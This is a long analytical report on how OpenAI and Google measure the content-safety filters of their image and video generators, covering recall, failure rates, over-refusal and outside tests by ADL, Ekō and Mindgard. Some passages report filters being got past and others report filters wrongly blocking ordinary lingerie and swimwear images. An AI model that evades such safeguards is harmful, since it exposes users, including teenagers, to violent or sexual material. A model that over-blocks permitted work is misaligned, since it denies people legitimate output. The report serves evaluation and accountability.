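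Violence and gore has the lowest not_unsafe score of any category in the card, including political persuasion, which the table omits. Self-harm, by contrast, has hardly any misses but the most false alarms. The difference looks like a choice of threshold. OpenAI seems to have accepted wrongly blocking more self-harm videos to avoid missing dangerous ones, and to have been more permissive with violence.

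Both scores are better for sexual videos that use a real person's likeness than for those that don't. A different threshold cannot explain this, because moving a threshold improves one score at the expense of the other. OpenAI says it applies additional classifiers to videos of real people to prevent non-consensual nudity, racy output and graphic violence. The rule may also be easier to apply, since few cases are borderline if almost any sexualised clip of a real person is forbidden. Separating the two sexual categories improves on the GPT-4o addendum, which combined them. OpenAI did not divide violence in the same way, so the card has no figure for gory videos of real people.

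In the product, a prompt check ran before the output filters and would have stopped some requests, so the share of forbidden requests that ended in a violating video should have been lower than the table suggests. How much lower depends on whether the prompt check and the output filters made the same mistakes, as the first Sora's seem to have done. OpenAI does not report how many videos were in each category or how accurate its grader was.

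A miss rate of 4.9% can still let many violent clips through. If users requested a million videos in a day, and one request in a thousand broke the rules on violence and got past the prompt check, the output filters would miss 49 of the resulting videos. In the autumn of 2025, 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* described an account on X that had posted dozens of such clips since mid-October, most of them about ten seconds long. The report shows that the filters failed repeatedly on one kind of violence, but it doesn't measure how often they worked.

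Strangling may also be hard for the filters to catch, since it can be shown without blood or nudity. Fortune (2025) quoted Branch, a critic of the app, who said that OpenAI blocks nudity but that fetish content used to harass women still gets through. Such material falls between the categories for sex and violence, so a test set divided into those categories may contain little of it.

### Why the two cards cannot be compared

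The 97.59% in the Sora system card and the 96.04% in the Sora 2 system card measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI's protection against sexual content got worse.

| | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | About 200 violating samples per category | Thousands of adversarial prompts in total |
| Source of prompts | Early users, red teamers and GPT-4 | Red teamers |
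| What the score covers | Input checks, then the whole system | Output filters only |
| Sexual content | One score, including suggestive content | Two scores, divided by likeness |
| Violence | No score | 95.10% |
| Permitted content | Not scored for nudity | Scored in every category |

The 2024 figure for the first Sora includes the input checks, which did nearly all the blocking, while the 2025 figure for Sora 2 excludes them. The closest match to the Sora 2 score would be the share of violating clips that the first Sora's output check caught by itself, but OpenAI never published that number. Harder prompts could also lower a score even if the filters stayed the same.

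Between August and October 2025, ADL tested both Sora models on the same 50 prompts, a small comparison that OpenAI could have run itself. ADL's analysts based the prompts on antisemitic tropes, extremist slogans and references to mass shooters. The first Sora refused none of them and Sora 2 refused 30. Google's Veo 3 refused ten, and a model from the company Hedra refused two.

ADL's result is better evidence of progress from Sora to Sora 2 than anything in the system cards, although it concerns hateful material more than gore. Part of the gain may be narrow, because ADL had sent OpenAI several of the prompts after an earlier round of testing, and Sora 2 refused those. The 60% refusal rate is far below the 96.82% that OpenAI reported for extremism and hate, but the figures don't contradict each other, because the tests differed. ADL chose many coded phrases that a filter may not recognise,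 and it treated every prompt as one the tools should refuse. OpenAI graded finished videos against its own policy, which may have allowed some of ADL's clips.

### Whose face may appear

For video, rules on likeness replaced some of the filtering used elsewhere by keeping most real people out of the system. When the first Sora launched, only some adult users could upload images or videos of people. At Sora 2's launch, OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo, in which users recorded their own face and voice and decided who could use them. The app would not generate public figures from a text prompt or accept uploaded videos, and it restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people.

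By March 2026 OpenAI had loosened this restriction and let users turn photographs of family and friends into video if they attested that the people shown had consented. OpenAI said it applied stricter limits to these videos than to characters (formerly called cameos), and still stricter limits to images of children. Someone who appeared as a character could see every video made with it, including other users' drafts, and could withdraw permission, but a person in an uploaded photograph had to rely on the uploader to be honest about consent. The 98.40% score for sexual content with a real person's likeness dates from before this change, and OpenAI did not publish a new score with the new rules.

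In the same post, OpenAI said it had made its policies stricter for Sora than for still images because Sora's output is more realistic and adds motion and sound. A scene allowed in a ChatGPT image could therefore violate Sora's policies, which is another reason not to rank the video scores against those for GPT-4o's images.

### Ekō's test with teenage accounts

The Sora 2 card describes tighter thresholds for users who may be under 18 but gives no score for them. Ekō, which campaigns against corporate misconduct, tested this part of the product from outside and published its findings in November 2025. Its researchers opened four new accounts registered to boys and girls aged 13 and 14 and typed simple prompts, according to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*.

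Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) describes 22 videos that the researchers obtained and judged harmful, including role-played school shootings, a young girl snorting drugs and clips suggesting self-harm. Some prompts that did not mention race produced videos of Black boys who were armed or aggressive. Within minutes of sign-up, the app also recommended antisemitic caricatures, racist memes and violent animations to the researchers' accounts. The group also documented simulated sexual violence.

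This test covered the finished product with every safeguard in place, under conditions close to a teenager's first day on the app. It also covered the feed, where users can see violent material they didn't request. In its rules for the feed, OpenAI promised to filter out content that was harmful or age-inappropriate for teen accounts, but the system card gives no score for that filter either.

The main weakness is that Ekō's public statement gives the number of successes but not the number of attempts. Twenty-two videos from 25 prompts would mean that the safeguards hardly worked, while 22 from 2,000 would be better than OpenAI's own result. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Sora 2*, attributes a success rate of 61% to the full report. If that is right and refers to the same videos, Ekō made about 36 attempts, so the underlying rate could be anywhere between 45% and 75%. But the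 post is a shaky source, because it reports that the worst recommendations appeared within three hours, while Ekō's statement reports that they appeared within minutes.

Ekō also decided for itself what counted as harmful. Its count of 22 treats a school shooting acted out by teenagers, which plainly conflicts with rules meant to protect minors, the same as a milder clip of teenagers smoking from a bong. The researchers ran no adult accounts for comparison, so the test cannot show whether the teen settings blocked anything extra. Ekō is also a campaign group with a stake in the result, and its statement attacks OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure and calls on regulators to act. The videos still show that simple prompts from a 13-year-old's account could produce violent scenes, but they don't establish how often this happens.

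Neither Ekō's statement nor Futurism's article includes a response from OpenAI. In a safety post four months later, the company did not mention the test and repeated that Sora limited mature output for teenagers and filtered their feeds. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, had already rated Sora 2 an "Unacceptable Risk" in October 2025, citing a relative lack of safety features.

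### After Sora

OpenAI closed the Sora product on April 26, 2026, according to a notice now attached to its *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The reason seems to have been cost. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* described the closure as part of wider cuts to side projects that used a lot of server capacity.

The model may return under another owner. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks to pass Sora to a startup that planned to sell it as a professional film-making tool, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The startup's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead research on Sora. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would receive the model's weights, the files that make it run. If it does, OpenAI's scores will not apply to the startup's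 version, because they measured filters that OpenAI ran around the model. A film studio would also probably want looser limits on violence than those on an app open to 13-year-olds.

Google and xAI continued to develop video generators after OpenAI withdrew. Google reports safety results for its video models relative to the previous model, so its figures cannot be compared with Sora's. ADL gave every product the same 50 prompts, which allows comparison between companies, but the set included none that the tools should accept.

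## ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 (2026): what each safeguard catches

OpenAI's check on finished clips from the first Sora stopped only about one in eight of the violating samples that had passed the prompt check. That figure came from five or six samples, too few to show whether a second check is worth having. OpenAI published far better evidence on April 21, 2026, in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a successor to GPT-4o's image generator. OpenAI ran its prompt and image checks on the same 685 violating images and reported how many each caught.

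The system card for Images 2.5 followed on September 8. It reports results by type of content, with separate figures for sexual content and for violence and gore, but does not separate the two checks.

### Two checks on the same 685 images

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to draw out policy-violating images across all its safety categories, and had the model generate an image for each. 685 of the images (22.0%) broke the policy, according to the consensus of ten automatic gradings.

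ChatGPT doesn't generate an image from a blocked prompt, but in the test OpenAI let the model generate every image, then worked out what each check would have done on its own. The image check caught 598 of the 685 (87.3%). The prompt check caught 529 (77.2%), including 60 that the image check missed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
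|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

Together the checks caught 658 images, for a combined recall of 96.1%. The 27 images that got past both amount to 0.87% of the 3,112 prompts, and OpenAI reports the remaining 99.1% as safe output.

The two checks mostly failed on different images. The prompt check missed 156 images, and the image check caught 129 of those (83%), close to its 87% on the full set. The other 27 got past both checks. If the errors had been independent, about 20 would have, so the checks seem to have only a slight tendency to miss the same images.

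This result is very different from Sora's one in eight. Better checks may explain some of the difference, but so may the test method. Some of Sora's apparent misses may have been harmless clips, whereas the grader judged that all 685 images in the April test broke the policy.

The image check is stronger, but the prompt check was still useful because it alone caught 60 images. OpenAI does not describe these images. The prompts may have named real people whose faces the image check did not recognise, so it would have mistaken compromising pictures of them for pictures of invented adults.

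All these numbers depend on the grader, and OpenAI published no comparison of the grader's verdicts with human ones. The grader passed 2,427 images. If it was wrong about 1% of them, and both checks made the same mistake, another 24 violating images got through and the true failure rate was nearly double the published one. The grader may also have wrongly flagged some of the 27.

### Why thinking mode has lower recall but the same failure rate

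Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about a request and can search the web before drawing. At launch, OpenAI offered the full version only to paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*. Almost the same share of prompts ended in a violating image in thinking mode as in standard mode, although combined recall was lower in thinking mode, at 87.5% against 96.1%.

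The two results fit together because a violating image reaches the user only if the model makes it and both checks miss it. The share of prompts with that outcome is the number of missed images divided by the number of prompts. That can be split into two fractions: violating images divided by prompts, and missed images divided by violating images. The second fraction is whatever recall leaves over, so:

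**share shown = share violating × (1 − combined recall)**

- Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.94% = 0.87%
- Thinking mode: 6.68% × 12.5% = 0.84%

In thinking mode, the model made less than a third as many violating images per prompt as it did without it, but the checks missed a little over three times as large a share of them. As a result, nearly the same number of violating images per prompt got past the checks in both modes.

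OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violating images to training the thinking model to turn an adversarial request into a safe one and draw that instead, an approach it calls safe completions. It does not explain why recall fell, but converting its counts to rates per 1,000 prompts gives a strong hint.

| Violating images per 1,000 prompts | Standard mode | Thinking mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
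| Both checks caught | 150.7 | 24.9 | −83% |
| Only the image check caught | 41.5 | 26.5 | −36% |
| Only the prompt check caught | 19.3 | 7.1 | −63% |
| Neither caught | 8.7 | 8.4 | −4% |
| All violating images | 220.1 | 66.8 | −70% |

Most of the violating images that disappeared were ones that both checks would have stopped anyway. The number that neither check catches hardly declined. So the checks have not necessarily become worse. The model now handles the obvious requests itself, which leaves a smaller, harder set for the checks.

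Another possible explanation is that in thinking mode the model can develop a short prompt into a detailed picture, so the element that breaks the policy may come from the model's elaboration rather than the user's prompt. The prompt check would then have little to detect. Its recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, while the image check's fell only from 87.3% to 76.9%. This difference fits both explanations, because removing the most blatant prompts would also lower the prompt check's recall most. OpenAI could distinguish between them by measuring how well the checks handle standard-mode images from the prompts that still produced violating images in thinking mode.

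The final rates are too close to show which mode is safer. Given sampling error, the true rate could be about 0.6% to 1.3% in standard mode and 0.6% to 1.1% in thinking mode. The range for thinking mode should be wider, because OpenAI got its 6,944 images by running the same 3,112 prompts more than once, and a repeat adds less information than a new prompt. The total isn't a multiple of 3,112, so some prompts probably counted more often than others. If those prompts were more likely to produce violations, the 6.7% figure is too high.

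If both checks stopped working, about 220 of every 1,000 adversarial prompts would produce a violating image in standard mode, compared with about 67 in thinking mode. Users are more likely to receive a harmless picture in thinking mode and a refusal in standard mode.

### Sexual prompts end in blocks, violent prompts in safe images

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, Flare and Sunburst, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts as a baseline. *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes Sunburst as slower and more precise than Flare. Every prompt resulted in a safe image, a block, or a violating image that would have reached the user.

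| Category | Model | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual | 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual | 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 2.5 Sunburst | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Violence and gore | 2.5 Flare | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% |
| Violence and gore | 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% |

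Sunburst's failure rates for sexual and violent prompts are almost the same, but about nine in ten sexual prompts were blocked, while more than eight in ten violent prompts produced a picture that the policy allows. The earlier Images 2.0 shows the same pattern.

Sexual content differs from the other eight categories, including hate, self-harm and political content, where Sunburst produced a safe image for between 73% and 90% of prompts. OpenAI does not explain the difference, so the explanation below is inference.

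One likely cause is OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT, which bars erotica but only "extreme gore", with exceptions for artistic, historical and similar contexts (quoted in Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a republished BBC report). A model can therefore stay within the rules by answering a request for carnage with a restrained battle scene, while a toned-down erotic picture may still be erotic and so break them.

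The difference could also come from the prompts. If the sexual prompts were explicit and the violent ones more ambiguous, the results would look like this even with identical safeguards. OpenAI published no examples from either category.

A third possible explanation is how OpenAI counts blocks. Its column is headed "Unsafe Generation Blocked", but it counts any adversarial prompt that OpenAI's moderation blocked. When the prompt check stops a request, no image exists, so nobody can know whether the image would have broken the policy. A prompt check that reacts strongly to sexual wording would therefore add requests to that column even if the model would have drawn something harmless. The 89.1% may not mean that the model tried to make a violating image nine times out of ten.

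Separate results for each check in each category would help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI broke down its April results only by check and its September results only by category.

If the blocked requests would have produced violating images, protection against sexual content depends far more on the checks than protection against violent content does. With Sunburst, 89.6% of sexual prompts and 16.9% of violent ones would count as violating before any block. By the formula, if combined recall fell to 95% in both categories, the share of prompts ending in a violating image would rise from 0.52% to 4.5% for sexual content, but only from 0.64% to 0.85% for violent content.

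Flare's results for violence resemble those of thinking mode. It made safe images more often than Images 2.0, a statistically significant difference, but the same share of prompts ended in a violating image. The checks had fewer violating images to catch, but they caught a slightly smaller share of them, about 86% instead of 90%.

The sexual category may leave out some of the most harmful material. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in its "Other" category, along with religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards, and requests based on an uploaded image. Sexual deepfakes could fall under either category. Sunburst's failure rate for "Other" was 1.64%, three times its rate for sexual content. Unlike the Sora 2 card, this card doesn't show how much of that involved real people.

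### One image in 193

OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages limit the possible totals. The smallest that reproduce all the published figures are 193 sexual prompts and 467 violent ones. If those are the actual totals, Sunburst's 0.52% represents one image.

A rate based on so few failures is very uncertain. The last column below gives 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true failure rates compatible with the count.

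| Category | Model | Violating images shown | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.5 Sunburst | 1 of 193 | 0.52% | 0.01% to 2.9% |
| Sexual | 2.0 | 4 of 193 | 2.07% | 0.6% to 5.2% |
| Violence and gore | 2.5 Sunburst | 3 of 467 | 0.64% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Violence and gore | 2.0 | 9 of 467 | 1.93% | 0.9% to 3.6% |

Sunburst, the new model, let through a quarter as many sexual images as Images 2.0 and a third as many violent ones, but the intervals overlap a good deal in both comparisons.

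Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide. Because OpenAI ran both models on the same prompts, it could use a more sensitive method, McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the two models had different outcomes. If the models were equally safe, each would fail on about half of those prompts. The test gives the probability that equally safe models would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed, and OpenAI calls a difference significant if that probability is below 5%.

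The difference for sexual content is not statistically significant, whichever prompt Sunburst failed. If Images 2.0 also failed that prompt, then three prompts were failed only by Images 2.0 and none only by Sunburst. If the two models were equally likely to fail, a split at least that uneven would occur 25% of the time. If Sunburst's one failure was on a different prompt, the split is four to one, and the probability is 37.5%.

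On violence, at least one of Sunburst's three failures must have been on a prompt for which Images 2.0 had let nothing through. If Images 2.0 had also failed all three prompts, there would be six prompts that only Images 2.0 failed and none that only Sunburst failed. That split has a probability of 3.1%, so OpenAI would have marked it as significant, but it reports that no difference in violating images shown met the threshold.

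The same note confirms the size of the violence set, because a set twice as large would need 18 failures against 6 to give the same percentages, and that difference would have been significant however the failures overlapped. The sexual set could still contain 386 prompts, which would narrow the ranges somewhat.

OpenAI says, correctly, that minor regressions from Images 2.0 are not statistically significant, but this test had little chance of detecting a change in either direction. It did not detect a threefold difference in violence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, a tester comparing two separate samples would need about 2,300 prompts per model, five times as many as the violence category has. Both 2.5 models let through 0.00% of extremist images, but the figures are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and zero failures in 39 is compatible with a true failure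 rate as high as 9%.

The significant results are in the other two columns. Overall, both new models made safe images more often than Images 2.0 and had fewer requests blocked. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three should look significant by chance. It marked twelve as significant, but these form six pairs, because a rise in safe images nearly always means a fall in blocks.

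### The same model with two failure rates

Across all categories in the September card, violating images would have reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. The April card reported a much lower rate for Images 2.0, 0.87% in standard mode. Sunburst did better than Images 2.0 in the September comparison, but it would look worse if its rate were compared with the April figure.

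OpenAI may have used the same prompts in September as in April, although a change of prompts would be the most obvious explanation for the different results. The overall percentages in September fit a set of 3,112 prompts, the number used in April, with 34 violating images shown for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0. Other totals also fit, so this doesn't prove that the set was the same. If it was, the count for Images 2.0 rose from 27 to 51, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

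Thinking mode does not explain it either. OpenAI does not say which mode it used for the baseline, but 24.7% of the prompts led to a violating image or a block. That is close to the 22.0% rate of violating images in standard mode and far from the 6.7% rate in thinking mode.

The violating share rose from 22.0% to 24.7%, and recall fell from 96.1% to 93.4%, if every block in the September figures counts as a violating image caught. Both changes raised the failure rate, but the fall in recall had the larger effect. Alone, it would have raised the rate to about 1.5%, while the larger violating share would have raised it to only about 1.0%.

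A stricter grader would produce this pattern, because it would count more borderline images as violating, and the checks would tend to let those images through. In April OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements. The September card does not mention a consensus and describes the labels only as automated, so the grading may well have changed.

OpenAI may also have changed the safeguards in the meantime, perhaps loosening a check that had blocked too many permitted requests. Neither card includes enough information to tell. The 1.09% figure should therefore be compared with 1.64%, which came from the same test, rather than with 0.87%.

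### No score for over-refusal

Neither card includes an over-refusal score. The March 2025 addendum included one with every safety score, but in 2026 OpenAI tested only with prompts meant to produce violations.

Precision cannot be calculated from the published results. In the April test, OpenAI ran both checks on the 685 violating images but did not report how many the checks would have blocked of the 2,427 images that the grader passed. That number would have given some idea of precision, although not all of those blocks would have been mistakes, because the prompts asked for forbidden material.

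Some developers thought the checks were too strict. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that the API rejected requests with moderation set to "low", although ChatGPT always accepted them. The error message listed the output check as the stage and "sexual" as the category. This is a single complaint with no rejection rate, but the message shows that outside testers could measure the checks separately, as they can with Google's image models.

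### What a fixed test set can show about new requests

OpenAI says that its September findings apply to "a fixed adversarial test set" and to the models and safeguards it tested. Fixed prompts allow the paired comparison described above. Without them, a change in the score could reflect easier or harder prompts.

The disadvantage is that a fixed set becomes less representative as developers work with it. If OpenAI reused its April prompts, its staff had at least four months to study and correct the failures. A correction may work for every similar request or for little more than the wording in the test. Something like this may have happened when Sora 2 refused prompts that the ADL had already sent to OpenAI. The confidence intervals describe the uncertainty from having 467 violent prompts instead of many thousands of the same kind. They assume that future requests will resemble the ones in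 the set, so they do not account for the set becoming less representative.

Capital FM reported that in mid-2026 the British security company Mindgard obtained sexualised and graphically violent images from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI said it had added safeguards. This does not contradict the 99.1% in the April card, because Mindgard was looking for a weakness and the report gives no number of attempts from which to calculate a rate. But a high average on known prompts could not have ruled out such a weakness. If the September set repeated the April set, it contained no prompts written in response to Mindgard's finding, so the improvement from 1.64% to 1.09% is not evidence that the new safeguards worked. In October, Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers had again got past OpenAI's and Google's filters against nude images.

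The September results also suggest that different prompts fail from one version to the next. If the total was 3,112, the overall difference between 51 failures and 34 could be statistically insignificant only if the two models mostly failed on different prompts. At least two dozen of Sunburst's 34 failures would then have been on prompts that Images 2.0 did not fail. Some of this is probably chance, because an image generator draws a different picture each time. A prompt that passed once may fail on another attempt, and a user can try as often as the service allows.

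OpenAI could keep the fixed set of prompts for comparing versions and, for each release, add a second set written by people who had not worked on the safeguards. The gap between the two scores would show how much of the improvement was specific to the old prompts.

Small differences in these rates matter because the systems produce so many images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the total at 4 billion a week across ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those images come from prompts like the ones in the test. If one in a thousand did, and Sunburst's overall rate applied, about 44,000 violating images would reach users every week. At Images 2.0's rate in the same test, about 66,000 would.

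## Google's image and video models: results reported against the previous model

Readers cannot make the same weekly estimate for Imagen 4, the image generator Google released in May 2025, because its model card gives no failure rate. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) reports its safety results in one sentence, which states that the model performed "similar to or better than Imagen 3", its predecessor, on tests for violations such as violence, hate, explicit sexualization and over-sexualization.

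Google does not define over-sexualization. The term probably covers suggestive pictures that users didn't ask for, like the ones OpenAI found in an early version of DALL·E 3. The card lists deliberate misuse and failures in innocent use as the two main risks.

### How Google tests a model before release

Google ran development evaluations to check for policy violations while it was still improving Imagen 4. Specialised teams independent of the developers wrote and ran assurance evaluations on content safety, including child safety. Red teamers looked for weaknesses throughout. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the results and decided whether to release the model.

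The comparison with Imagen 3 covers only the development evaluations. Google reports no results for the assurance evaluations, which would be better evidence because the model's developers did not write them. It also doesn't report what its red teamers found. They were all from inside Google, whereas OpenAI hired outsiders to test GPT-4o's image generator.

Google ran these tests on the Imagen 4 model itself and expected to run more once it built the model into products. The result may therefore leave out the effect of filters that a product adds. For Sora 2, OpenAI scored only the filters, so percentages from the two companies would have measured different safeguards.

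The process for later models is similar, with some changes for video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (May 2026), the card for a model that makes and edits video with sound, adds automated red teaming, which tests the model on a larger scale than people can. The card does not mention separate assurance evaluations, but Google says its list is incomplete. Google also restricted users' ability to change what a person says in an existing video while it worked out how to offer this safely.

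### What the later cards report

Google's newer image generators belong to its Gemini family and are also called Nano Banana. Three of their model cards, all from Google DeepMind, describe the safety tests in almost the same words: *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). None of them gives a content-safety result, even relative to the previous model.

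| Model | Date of card | Results for quality | Results for content safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | May 2025 | Ratings and win rates against other models | "Similar to or better than Imagen 3" |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | Ratings with margins of error | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | Ratings with margins of error | None |
| Gemini Omni Flash (video) | May 2026 | Promised for a later release | None |
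| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 | Ratings with margins of error | None |

The three Gemini image cards also cover violence in less detail than the Imagen 4 card did. Their list of harmful content includes sexually explicit material but has no category for gore. It mentions violence only as an example of harassment, "encouraging violence against people". The list also includes medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, which suggests that Google wrote it mainly for text. Google presents the list as partial, so the company may well test for gore, but the cards do not show that it does.

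For further safety details, Google refers readers of the Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). That card covers the underlying model, which writes text, and its written answers cannot show how often the image generator draws violent content such as a severed limb.

Google does publish safety numbers for some text models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports a change of −3.9% from Gemini 3 Flash in automated tests of written answers to written prompts. It also mentions over-refusal (unjustified refusals), which the image cards do not.

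Google has released more image and video models since June. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists cards for Nano Banana 2.1, dated October 6, 2026, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, dated November 5. Nangia (2026) announced the video model the same day in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, with clips of up to 15 seconds.

### What a relative result can show

A relative result is more informative when it comes with numbers, as Google's quality ratings show. Human raters compare pictures from two models side by side, and Google converts their choices into scores using the Elo rating system from chess. Only the difference between two Elo scores is meaningful. The table gives the scores for general image editing from the three Gemini image cards.

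| Model | November 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 996 | 913 | 893 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 1127 | 1051 | 1054 |
| Gap | 131 | 138 | 161 |

The older model's score fell by 103 points in seven months, but Google had changed the competing models, and perhaps the prompts, so the drop doesn't mean that the model's pictures got worse. The gap between the two models changed much less. On the usual Elo scale, a 131-point gap means that raters prefer the newer model about 68% of the time, and a 161-point gap means about 72%.

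If Google compared the safety of two models by running them on the same prompts with the same grader, readers would learn which one failed less often and by how much, but not whether either model was safe enough for a particular use.

Two companies could each announce that their new image generator produces 10% fewer images that violate its policies than the old one, even if company A's old model failed on 1% of adversarial prompts and company B's failed on 20%.

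| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Old failure rate | 1% | 20% |
| New failure rate | 0.9% | 18% |
| Violating images per 10,000 prompts, old model | 100 | 2,000 |
| Violating images per 10,000 prompts, new model | 90 | 1,800 |
| Violating images avoided | 10 | 200 |
| Prompts per model needed to detect the change | about 148,000 | about 6,000 |

Company B's new model still fails twenty times as often as company A's, although the announcements are identical. Company B also prevented far more violating images. The last row gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change when each model is tested on a separate sample. Small relative improvements are hardest to prove for the safest models because they produce so few failures. Testing both models on the same prompts would usually reduce the number needed, but a claimed 10% improvement based on a few hundred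 prompts would deserve little trust at either company.

"Ten per cent" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a relative change or a change in percentage points. A fall of ten percentage points would halve company B's failure rate but would be impossible for company A. The −3.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash is ambiguous in the same way. If the minus sign means fewer violations, a relative change would mean 961 violations for every 1,000 from the older model, while a change in percentage points would mean that the older model failed on at least 3.9% of the prompts.

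The phrase "similar to or better than" is less informative than any of these numbers. It could mean that Imagen 4 improved on hate and stayed the same on violence, or the other way round. If the test was small, "similar" may also include a real decline. In a test of 200 prompts, a rise from four violating images to eight would not be statistically significant, even though the failure rate had doubled.

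Small declines can also add up. Google's index lists five Gemini image models with cards dated between September 2025 and October 2026. If each model in such a series failed 10% more often than the one before, a failure rate of 2% would reach 2.9% by the fifth model, even if the developer called every result "similar". Comparing each model with the same older model would reveal this rise, but comparing it only with the previous model would not. There is no evidence that this happened at Google.

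Video models are also harder to compare because a longer clip has more time to contain a violation. If the risk were fairly low and the same in every second, a 15-second clip would be about one and a half times as likely to contain a violation as a 10-second clip. A new model that makes longer clips could therefore do worse per clip but no worse per second, so comparisons between video models need to state clip length.

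In outside tests by Cheng and colleagues, Imagen 3 gave fewer safe responses than DALL·E 3. This suggests that matching Imagen 3 was not a demanding target for Imagen 4, although the tests applied the researchers' own standard rather than Google's policy.

### Should Google publish the rates?

Google does not explain in these cards why it leaves out absolute rates, but there is a reasonable argument for comparing a model with its predecessor. Policies and tests change, and testing both models together keeps those changes from distorting the comparison. Google says that it refines its automatic graders to reduce errors and updates its sets of prompts, so a rate from 2025 and a rate from 2026 may come from quite different tests. OpenAI's two very different failure rates for Images 2.0 show how misleading a comparison between tests can be.

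Developers also have reasons to keep test prompts and failure rates secret. Published prompts can end up in training data, and a model may then learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer in general. People who want output that breaks the rules can also study them. A failure rate on adversarial prompts is easy to misquote as the rate in everyday use, or to compare unfairly with a figure from a company with a looser policy.

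These are good reasons to run both models on the same test and keep the prompts private, but weaker reasons to withhold the rates. OpenAI published rates for Images 2.0 and 2.5 from the same test without releasing the prompts, so readers could compare the models and see the rate the earlier one started from. Published rates can be misquoted, but a developer can reduce that risk by describing the test next to the number.

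The missing rates matter most to people deciding whether to use the model. A company choosing an image generator for a children's homework site needs to know roughly how often it produces gore, and it can't learn that from a report that the model is no worse than last year's. A safety comparison also doesn't show how much an improvement increased refusals of harmless requests.

### Filters and block codes

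Developers who use Google's models through Google Cloud receive numerical codes when content is blocked. Google Cloud lists the codes for sexual and violent content.

| Content detected | Code for a prompt | Codes for an image |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 90789179 | 63429089, 43188360 |
| Violence | 61493863 | 56562880 |

Some blocks depend on settings that the developer chooses. One filter blocks images that contain a person or a face if the request's settings don't allow them. Another blocks images of children, depending on the settings or on whether the customer is on an approved list. Google says in its documentation that the codes generally depend on which filters the developer configures, but it doesn't mention settings in its descriptions of the sexual and violence filters or specify whether a developer can relax these two filters.

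Google's usage policy applies to every customer and forbids sexually explicit images and NCII whatever the filter settings. The documentation's summary of that policy mentions violent extremism but not gore, so a developer who receives code 56562880 learns that a filter detected violence, but not how much violence Google would have accepted.

Several filters check only the text of the prompt. Google has codes for "vulgar" and "toxic" prompts, but none for vulgar or toxic images. A request for a harmless picture could therefore fail because of crude language, but might pass if worded politely.

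### Complaints about blocked fashion images

In *Nano Banana Pro*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, people who make fashion images complain that the filters on Gemini 3 Pro Image, popularly called Nano Banana Pro, have become too strict. The first poster, who works in the lingerie and sleepwear trade, reports that the model now rejects ordinary product pictures of lingerie, swimwear and even everyday clothing. The poster asks Google to consider returning to the settings it used before January 20, evidently in 2026, since the model came out in November 2025.

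Other users describe similar problems. A swimwear designer reports that a prompt for a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle set off the filter. Another user tried to use Google's video tool Flow to make videos of a fictional woman in a dress taking a selfie, and got a "harmful content" warning every time. One person recommends switching to Qwen Image 2.0, a rival model that generated images of swimwear. None of the posts appears to be a reply from Google.

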